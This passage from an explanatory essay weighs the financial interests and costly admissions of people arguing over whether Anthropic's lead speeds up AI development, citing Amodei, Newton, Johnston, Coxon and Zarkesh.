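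People on every side of the dispute have financial interests. Amodei runs a company worth more than a trillion dollars, and employees who own shares lose money if slowing down lowers its value. Newton, who urged readers to take the warnings seriously, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the idea that AI safety is a "psyop" because they want AI left unregulated. He accepts that many groups warning about AI are also well funded.

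Statements deserve more weight when the speaker gives something up to make them, or when they help the other side. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his equity vested (*Scoop*, 2026), so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be mistaken. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, and Zarkesh credits Anthropic for its recent sacrifices, though each concession weakens the speaker's own case. They agree that leading has a downside and that Anthropic has sometimes slowed itself down, but they disagree about whether it has slowed down enough to make up for how much it accelerated the field.
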